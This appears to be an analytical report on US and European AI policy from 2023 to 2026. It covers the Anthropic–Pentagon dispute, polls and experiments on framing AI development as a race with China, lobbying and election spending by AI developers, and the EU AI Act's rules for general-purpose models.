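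This supports the advocates' hope that fear of a rival can bring funding to work only loosely connected with the contest, such as graduate fellowships. But the foundation's budget had more than doubled between 1956 and 1957, before the launch, so Sputnik accelerated a rise that had begun for other reasons. Most of the new research also helped the country compete in some way, at least in the long run. Safety testing is harder to justify as a way to compete if it sometimes leads to a recommendation to wait.

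In her foreword to the 2023 paper on the British institute, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She meant that people had been surprised by a technology they had made themselves, and she named no foreign rival. Britain responded with a testing institute, whereas the United States, afraid of falling behind the Soviet Union, had responded to Sputnik mostly with rockets, laboratories and schools.

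### What closeness cost Anthropic

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that a government can act against a developer that works closely with it. The company held one of the four Pentagon contracts, and the armed forces used its Claude models on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, but Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human.

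The government argued that elected leaders and military commanders, not a contractor, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the measures, finding that they looked like punishment for the company's public disagreement. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington left a related designation in place.

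The Pentagon had a reasonable point about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument for putting the state in charge. But a military can enforce that principle by ending the contract and buying from another company. The supply-chain label went further because it could also make other defence contractors avoid Anthropic.

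Anthropic tried to keep two limits on how the government could use its models, and officials used their buying power to remove them. People who want safety work closer to the state usually imagine the reverse, with officials restraining a reckless company. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work almost immediately and said it had kept similar limits. Whether or not OpenAI's contract protects those limits as well as Anthropic wanted, the government had another supplier ready, which weakens any single developer's bargaining position.

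In June the government went further and forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The article doesn't give the government's reason or the legal power it used, so the suspension could be the state stopping dangerous models, as many safety advocates want, or a continuation of the February dispute. Either way, it shows that Washington could take a frontier model off the market before Congress had passed any law on licensing.

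Anthropic seems to have been able to absorb the financial damage. The lost contract was worth at most $200 million, and the company later raised $81 billion in its share sale. The three-week suspension was half as long as the company's voluntary training delay in November. The British government kept working with Anthropic throughout, and Trump accepted its signature on the White House Accord seven months after banning its products. A smaller developer, or one that earned most of its money from the armed forces, might have had to give in.

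In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the US government block a model to prevent an imminent disaster, The Straits Times reports. The disaster would have to involve over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a judge would have to approve the decision.

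## Whether race arguments persuade the public

Politicians, companies and safety advocates all cite the race with China when they want something from the US government. Most polls suggest that American voters still prefer safety rules to developing AI as fast as possible. But these polls don't show whether race arguments change people's minds.

Polls that ask everyone to choose between safety and beating China show how people divide when given that choice, but not how they would have answered if nobody had mentioned China. An experiment can come closer to showing that. Researchers randomly assign people to read different arguments, or no argument, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text probably caused the difference.

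### An experiment on race messages

*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports such an experiment, which was part of a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm YouGov carried out from 6 to 14 June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe published their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a striking result. Some of their funding came from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

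Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. The control group read nothing more. Each of the other groups also read one of these messages:

- **Nationalist:** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more in AI and work with American companies to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo from a national security official compares China's programme to the Manhattan Project.
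- **War risks:** The two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they cannot understand or control, which could cause a rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. Elon Musk warns that competition over AI is the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** This message gives the same warning about escalation but quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but thought that good management could make it benefit the world.

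Participants then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

| Group | People | Agree with investing more | Disagree with investing more | Agree with cooperating |
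|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risks | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% |

The nationalist message did not increase support for military investment, and the common-humanity message had no clear effect on either answer. Only the war-risks message had a detectable effect, and only on support for investment. In that group, 18 per cent strongly agreed with investing more, compared with 23 per cent of the control group.

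Zhang and Dafoe describe this effect as a 27 per cent decrease, which makes it sound larger than it was. They scored the answers from −2 to 2, and their tables imply an average of about 0.613 in the control group and 0.446, or 27 per cent less, in the war-risks group. If they had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, the decrease would have been less than 5 per cent. In their summary, they more fairly write that the message "slightly decreases" support.

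The warning may have had little effect because many people saw no conflict between the two policies. Someone who believes an arms race is dangerous may want a stronger military for that reason. The correlation between support for the two policies was only −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other. In the war-risks group it was −0.12, so those people were slightly more likely to treat the policies as alternatives.

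Zhang and Dafoe conclude that people who warn about an arms race need to explain the policy trade-offs, for example that military investment could make cooperation with China less likely. This is a reasonable inference, but their experiment did not test it because none of the messages explained that trade-off. They suggest trying newspaper articles or videos that explain it.

The experiment also measured only the effect of adding a further argument, not the effect of race framing itself, because even the control group had read that an arms race was beginning. Perhaps the nationalist message failed because people had already taken in its main point. With about 500 people in each group, a difference of less than about six percentage points in agreement could also be due to chance. The questions were about military spending and were asked four years before the release of ChatGPT, so the results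 may not apply to safety rules today.

#### Newer experiments

No later published experiment appears to have compared race messages with a control group in the same way. Researchers have tested other messages, for example to see whether extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms. The forum post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment with a scenario in which China is about to hand control of its military to a self-improving AI and advisers recommend an immediate strike. Decisions in such an extreme crisis may have little to do with how people judge an argument against regulation.

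The most relevant recent experiment is in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each person compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI, which varied randomly in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

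Across the seven countries, people chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety, but no clear preference between national and international rules. The proposals did not mention a race with China, so these results cannot show whether a race argument would have weakened the preference for safety.

### What the polls asked

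Several organisations that commissioned polls also campaign on AI. The AI Policy Institute, whose 2024 poll TIME reported, advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. It published a later survey, *New Polling* (2026), with a statement from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network that "we need AI legislation now". *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups that wants stronger copyright protection from AI companies.

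America's New Majority Project (2024), a polling project of the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich, says in its advice on using its results that the threat of Chinese leadership in AI "can soften support for restrictions". It admits, however, that rapid development remains a minority position.

Other sponsors have less obvious reasons to want a pro-safety result. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a poll for which Fox News hired one Democratic and one Republican polling firm. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) presents a survey by Swartz's own firm, Change Research, which works mainly for Democratic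 and progressive clients. The news report *Poll* (2026) divides Donald Trump's voters by whether they identify with his MAGA movement.

| Poll and date | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024, in TIME | 1,040 Americans | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or going "as fast as possible" to be first to extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach |
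| Same poll | Same people | Using the American advantage to stop any country building a powerful system, through safety limits and tests, or building one as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% for stopping it |
| Gallup, 2025, in Vigers and Lall | National sample of adults | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for keeping the rules |
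| Fox News, December 2025, in Balara | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for careful development |
| Change Research, April 2026, in Swartz | 2,702 registered voters | Whether to have stricter rules even if that could cede the lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| *Poll*, May 2026 | Trump voters | Safe, well-regulated AI even if China develops faster, or beating China even with fewer safeguards | 54% of non-MAGA Trump voters chose safety; MAGA voters split 42% to 42% |

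Support for caution in the two AI Policy Institute questions depended heavily on the wording. Three-quarters of the voters in each party chose caution when it meant keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, an answer that someone worried mainly about China could also choose. When caution meant preventing every country from building a powerful system, support was 50 per cent. Still, 23 per cent chose to outpace China, so naming China did not produce a majority for racing.

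America's New Majority Project got a different result with a different kind of question in June 2024. It told people that slowing AI development in the United States could let China and its Communist Party lead the world in AI, then asked whether Chinese leadership in AI or rapid American development was the greater risk to Americans' safety. More people chose Chinese leadership. The introduction gave them a reason to fear China but none to fear AI. The question also didn't ask about any policy, and someone who considers China the greater danger may still want developers to test their models.

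Most of the other polls describe racing in a way that makes it sound reckless. Few people want anything done "as fast as possible" with fewer safeguards. Lawmakers seldom face such a stark choice, and are more likely to vote on whether developers must publish a safety plan or wait 60 days before using a new model. A poll would be more useful to them if it asked about a specific rule and included an estimate of the delay it would cause.

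Poll respondents also have to guess how much of the American lead a rule would eliminate. Scott Alexander estimated that testing rules like California's would shorten the lead by a few days, while a long mandatory pause could erase it. Someone who accepts stricter rules "even if" China gains may be thinking of either. These majorities are therefore good evidence that people support safety rules in general, but weak evidence that they would accept losing the lead.

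### Valuing the lead and wanting rules

Surveys about American leadership that don't mention safety can seem to contradict the trade-off polls. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025, which RAND paid for with its own income and philanthropic gifts. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 per cent rated the importance of the United States leading the world in AI at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about China leading at 6 or higher.

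Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. In it, 77 per cent called American leadership at least somewhat important, including 43 per cent who called it extremely or very important. Much of the apparent gap between the 43 per cent figure and the other survey's higher result comes from which answers each survey counts as calling leadership important. Groups also differed widely in how many people chose the top two categories. Among Republicans 54 per cent did so, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats, and among people aged 65 or older 56 per cent did so, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

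RAND concludes that the public and the White House agree about competition with China. Its results support this conclusion about the goal, but RAND did not ask whether people would give up safety rules to reach it. The administration's policy includes removing rules, which people could oppose even if they share its goal.

Gallup's survey shows that many people support both safety rules and an American lead in AI. Eighty per cent of adults would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 per cent must have given both answers. In March 2025, Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered voters and also found majorities for keeping the American lead and for stricter rules.

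These results are consistent, because people can support leadership when asked about it alone and still prefer something else when forced to choose.

Many Americans also don't believe their country is ahead. Pew found that 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was, while a third were unsure. Zhang and Dafoe found a weaker tendency in the same direction in 2018. Warnings about losing the lead may mean little to people who think it is already lost, or may alarm them more. In its account of the 2018 results, the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* warns that exaggerating China's abilities could increase tensions between the two countries.

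Competition with China may matter most to Trump's firmest supporters. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026, asking about regulation without setting it against competition with China. Overall, 65 per cent of respondents and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Two months later, MAGA voters split evenly in a survey that asked about beating China. But the two surveys covered different groups and used different wording, so only an experiment could show whether mentioning China made the difference.

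### Why lawmakers may respond differently

Lawmakers can ignore a large majority if few of those people vote based on the issue. The House passed its ten-year ban on state AI rules in May 2025, two months after Change Research found majority support for stricter rules. Most of these polls do not measure how much AI matters to people compared with prices or health care. Election results can give some idea of that, and in the 2026 midterms several candidates won after campaigning against the AI industry.

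Officials may also hear a stronger version of the race argument than voters do. Transformer says three ideas spread in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. A voter who hears only that America must beat China has less reason to give up a safety rule than an official who believes all three ideas. None of the polls asked people to assume that the first country to build AGI would gain permanent power.

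Lawmakers' backgrounds may also affect their views. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Most members of Congress fit that description, though the researchers did not survey them separately.

Some of the policymakers Abiri describes may believe the race argument, while others may already oppose regulation and use China as a convenient justification. Surveys of voters cannot distinguish these groups. Better evidence would come from an experiment that gave legislators or their staff different arguments about the same bill, or from records of lawmakers who changed their position after a briefing on China.

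## How developers try to influence policy

Developers can influence policy without winning over voters if they persuade the people who write the rules. They meet officials, answer government consultations, fund research and spend money on elections. Researchers have studied these efforts through interviews, news reports and public comments, and US law requires companies to disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. Nearly all of this evidence concerns what companies tried to do, which is much easier to document than what they achieved.

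### What policy experts see

Companies do much of their persuading in private, so Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts whose work brings them close to it. They found the experts through published lists, relevant employers, web searches and referrals from people they knew, and tried to include a range of political views. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them European. They did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

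That choice protected the study from company spin, but it also left out the people who know most about what company lobbyists ask for. The experts were not a random sample, so the figure of 15 out of 17 interviews can't be used to estimate what the whole field thinks. The interviewer also showed each expert a table of possible channels before asking which mattered most, and the table may have prompted some answers.

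| Channel | Interviews | Examples the experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the race with China; offering a company's own safety policy as the model for a rule |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, lobbying by trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories and professorships; supplying computing power that universities lack |
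| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data; publicising favourable uses of AI |
| Status | 7 | Presenting industry engineers as the only people who understand AI |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Political donations; invitations to speak |

An interviewee from a foundation said that companies regularly told policymakers in private conversations to avoid regulating general-purpose AI so that the United States could win an "AI arms race" with China. Agenda-setting could also work by keeping subjects out of discussion. A researcher in AI ethics thought that police, military and surveillance uses of AI went unexamined because of the attention paid to text and image generators.

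The experts explained their fear of weak or absent regulation by describing companies that sought exemptions, shifted duties from developers to the businesses that use their models, or kept to self-regulation. Only three interviews covered companies using rules to hold back competitors, and two of those experts doubted that this was happening. One, an economist, said that barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The other thought developers had no reason to build such barriers because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. Anthropic's share sale has since undermined that second argument.

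Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. Between them, they named 14 different goals that regulation should serve, so they would have found it hard to agree on what would count as capture.

### What news reports record

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger collection of alleged influence. It sorts the ways in which companies may capture regulation into 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, private meetings, retaliation against whistleblowers and "ethics washing", and looks for them in 100 news articles.

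The researchers drew 25 articles at random from 100 that members of their group had collected while discussing regulatory capture. The other 75 came from Reuters. To find them, the researchers searched Google News for articles on AI policy from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept the 683 Reuters articles whose titles contained certain words, narrowed these to 181 by checking the titles for relevance, and sampled 75.

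They counted 249 instances of the mechanisms and found at least one in 89 of the 100 articles. The most common group was influence over public debate and knowledge, which appeared in 55 articles. The second most common was what they call "elusion of law". They judged that companies had disregarded existing laws in 17 per cent of articles and misinterpreted them in 14 per cent. These were mainly laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

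Training a model on copyrighted books without permission may break the law, but it is a different problem from influencing policy because it doesn't change the law or persuade anyone to change it. It comes closer to capture if officials then don't enforce the law because the company pressured them, but that needs separate evidence. One of the mechanisms, "government adopting industry framing", describes something officials do, possibly because they agree with it.

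Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments that accompanied these activities. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 per cent of articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 per cent. Appeals to the national interest, which include talk of an AI race, came third, just ahead of competitiveness at 12 per cent.

The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from their own collection but in only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Officials moving to industry jobs, or the reverse, appeared in 24 per cent of the articles from their collection and 5 per cent of those from Reuters. Large technology companies lobby every quarter, so the low Reuters figure for lobbying mostly reflects how seldom routine lobbying is news. Journalists write instead about summits, lawsuits and famous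 executives. The researchers also filtered articles by title words, including "openai", "musk" and "meta", which probably pulled the sample further towards stories about companies.

The categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and they chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, overlapping ones for 44 and different ones for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any labels they could not agree on, so another pair of readers might well have reached a different total.

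Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. The press reports they counted show that companies use many methods, which is a good reason to look further, but the count cannot establish how serious the problem is.

### What companies write in public comments

Public comments provide evidence of how developers try to influence policy that doesn't depend on what journalists find interesting. When an American federal agency plans a rule or wants advice, it usually invites written comments from anyone and publishes them. One theory of regulatory capture holds that companies gain control in this process by overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else can match.

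Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of that theory in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026). They gathered the comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI that ten agencies had issued. After removing very short comments, mass campaigns and files they could not read, they had 2,664 left, including 709 from businesses. They used a language model to pick out every source a comment cited, and checked the model's accuracy against comments they had marked up by hand.

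A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited roughly seven to ten. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites.

This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with references, at least in public. It fits the interviews by Wei and colleagues, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. Tran and colleagues note that many companies call for "evidence-based" policy but supply less evidence than most other groups. However, a comment with few references can still be strong, because a company can describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and an official may find that more useful than ten academic papers.

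Trade associations cited laws more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which associations make the legal case for their members. If so, someone who reads only a developer's own comments could miss the arguments its association makes for it. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that such associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

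Companies were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Of the 779 organisations and people that commented, 38 made 55 per cent of the self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses. The "business" group also covers every kind of company, from hospital chains to chip designers, so these figures are weak evidence about frontier developers.

Nobody yet knows whether these comments changed anything, because many of the proposals have not become rules. Research on other subjects is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite studies in which businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that when agencies referred to a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

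### What companies spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects they raised and which institutions they contacted. The table combines several tallies of these reports and shows spending in millions of dollars. A dash means that no tally gives a reliable figure.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
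| Meta | 5.1 (July–September) | – | 26.3 | 7.1 (January–March) |
| Amazon | 4.3 (July–September) | – | 17.9 | – |
| Alphabet (Google) | 3.0 (July–September) | – | 13.1 | 4.1 (January–March) |
| Microsoft | 2.3 (July–September) | – | 9.4 | 2.6 (January–March) |
| Nvidia | – | 0.6 | 4.9 | 4.7 (January–September) |
| Anthropic | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 5.6 (January–September) |
| OpenAI | 0.3 (October–December) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 (January–September) |

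The 2023 figures for the four largest companies come from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). For 2025, Meta's total comes from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, Anthropic's from Quartz (2026), and those for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI's annual figures are sums of the quarterly reports listed on Ithildin, a little-known website. They total $5.01 million for 2023 to 2025, matching the Revolving Door Project's figure. Anthropic's first two figures are the least certain, because they come from PowerMap (2026), which presents other companies' 2025 totals as 2024 totals.

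The first-quarter figures for 2026 come from Fortune (2026) and the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group. Quartz and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* cover the second quarter, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) covers the third. The figure for OpenAI's spending in the first half of the year comes from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

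Frontier developers that barely lobbied in 2023 now lobby substantially. Anthropic spent about 80 per cent more on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Older technology companies still spend far more. In 2025, Meta spent more than four times as much as Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Its quarterly spending has grown slowly, from $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $5.8 million in the same quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

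Totals for lobbying spending vary with how it is counted. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the third-quarter spending of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting differences, since Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from the tax code. Another possible reason is that some tallies add the fees reported by outside lobbying firms, which can count the same money twice because a company's own report should already include what it pays those firms. Infobae also puts Nvidia's 2025 spending at $6 million, about a fifth more than other tallies.

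A larger problem is that the totals cover more than AI. Meta also lobbies on privacy, online safety, content moderation and taxes, and its reports do not break down the spending by issue. Counts of lobbyists are just as broad. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 federal lobbyists worked on AI at least once in 2025, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2022. They included people whose clients want protection from AI developers. In 2023, for example, the American recording industry's trade group lobbied on the use of AI in creative work.

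Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that the reports list the subjects a company lobbied on, but not whether it supported or opposed a proposal. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls in the third quarter of 2026. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips for China, and Nvidia loses sales because of them, so adding the two companies' spending together would probably combine money spent on opposite sides.

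OpenAI's lobbying covered antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors, security tests for frontier models, and oversight of AI safety, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. OpenAI raised the antitrust issue in the same quarter that Amodei asked for government help with coordination between developers. This shows that OpenAI took the issue to officials as well as to the public, but not how broad a protection it requested.

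### The two election networks

Election spending in 2026 was much larger than lobbying spending. Two rival networks fought the midterms mainly over AI regulation, largely through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money directly to candidates.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation of AI | Light federal regulation |
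| Named donors | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other safety advocates | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, investor Ron Conway and others |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Winning candidates for Congress | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |

NDTV Profit reported these figures when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Public First supplied its own spending total. Anthropic donated to Public First as a company. Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, but OpenAI is not among the donors named.

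Infobae reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained in October that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. That was not true of Public First and its rival network, since Public First spent more, but that comparison leaves out other money. Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, spent more than $445 million on the elections for many reasons besides AI.

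#### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, where one party almost always wins, so its higher win rate does not show that its money was more effective. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 per cent chance. It can expect about 43 wins out of 48, or 90 per cent, even if its advertisements change no votes.

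Suppose another network backs 17 candidates who would each have a 40 per cent chance of winning without its help, so about seven would be expected to win. If ten win, the network may have added three members to Congress, although its win rate is only 59 per cent. Even that is uncertain, because ten or more would win about 9 per cent of the time if the network had no effect. Judging either real network would require a good estimate of each candidate's chances before the money arrived.

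A donor can sensibly support a candidate who is going to win anyway, because the winner may be more willing to take a call from someone who helped. In that case the donor is buying access, and the election result doesn't show whether the donation secured it.

Safe seats can also have hard-fought primaries. Public First helped Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, narrowly win hers. In the table, her November victory looks the same as a win by a candidate who never faced a serious opponent.

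#### The Bores primary

The most expensive direct contest between the networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. One candidate, State Assembly member Alex Bores, had written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. In October 2025, Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* noted that the seat was safely Democratic, so the primary would decide who won it. It predicted that the industry's super PACs would try to defeat Bores as a warning to other politicians.

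Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, which is evidence against the view that spending decides elections. His loss also doesn't prove that Leading the Future's spending decided this race, because his opponent Micah Lasher, a protégé of the retiring congressman, might have won without any help. Attack advertisements may do more per dollar than supportive ones, but a single race is not enough to establish that.

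Leading the Future lost support after its victory in the primary. OpenAI employees objected strongly to Brockman's support for the network, and he withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, three times what the network had spent on the race. Conway, its only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. NDTV Profit reports that the result also mobilised safety advocates. If the network aimed to frighten politicians away from AI regulation, the November results were discouraging, because two other politicians who wrote major state AI bills, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help.

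Public First was not solely responsible for that, because many voters already agreed with the candidates who favoured regulation. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

### What the money achieved

Helping candidates win office does not guarantee that they will support the laws their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". Politicians can accept help and then do what their voters want, especially if the advertisements never mentioned AI.

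Cryptocurrency companies set the precedent that worries safety advocates. Their super PAC, Fairshake, has a reputation for using its money to frighten members of Congress into passing favorable laws. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued in 2025 that the evidence of Fairshake swinging elections was weak and that much of its influence came from marketing. Even so, lawmakers who believe a group can end their careers may give in before it spends anything.

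Leading the Future also has an advantage when it only wants to stop a law. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 opponents can block it. The industry would normally face the same hurdle in passing a federal law that overrides state AI rules. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* reports that companies have so far failed to persuade Congress to adopt one, despite spending heavily.

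Nvidia's lobbying spending rose nearly eightfold between 2024 and 2025, and the White House then reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* presents this as a reward for big spenders. The timing is consistent with that, but the reversal could also have other explanations, including Jensen Huang's direct access to the president and the administration's own wish to spread American technology. Nvidia later spent a record $2.15 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, but in November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad.

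Trouble with the government can also lead a company to lobby more, which makes it harder to judge what lobbying achieves. Anthropic's lobbying spending set a company record in the second quarter of 2026, the same quarter in which the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models. According to Fakti.bg, officials used export controls to do this because of concerns about cybersecurity. Anthropic probably spent more because it had more to lose, so the suspension is weak evidence that lobbying hurt the company.

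Failures such as the one over state AI rules are visible because Congress considered a proposal and did not pass it. Successful agenda-setting may leave no vote to examine, so lobbying and election records would not show it. Researchers can study influence more easily when a proposal exists in writing, because they can compare the text from before and after a company requested changes with the requests themselves.

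## What developers asked for and what lawmakers wrote

Even if a change to a bill matches a company's request, the company may not have caused it, because others may have wanted it too. Developers have had allies in most of their disputes over AI law since 2022. But the legal texts show how much of what each company wanted became law, and who could have refused.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

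When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Legislators later considered treating some general-purpose systems as high-risk too. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. TIME reported in 2023 that Google and Microsoft had lobbied for a similar result. The European Parliament kept general-purpose models out of the high-risk category but gave them separate, lighter duties.

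European developers wanted more than that. France's Mistral, whose advisers included the former digital minister Cédric O, and Germany's Aleph Alpha lobbied for lighter rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of the underlying models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Supporters feared that Europe would fall further behind American and Chinese companies. This race argument was about industry and did not depend on a belief in AGI.

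The final agreement in December 2023 rejected self-regulation. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the law presumes that it carries "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model. Open-weight developers won an exemption from some of the paperwork, but only for models without systemic risk. Less than three months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard it argue for European independence.

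A code of practice then spelled out how developers could comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. More than 40 European executives, including Mistral's, asked for a two-year delay to the Act's main duties. The Commission turned them down that summer, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025.

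### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. An early version would also have let the state seek penalties for careless safety practices before any disaster had happened.

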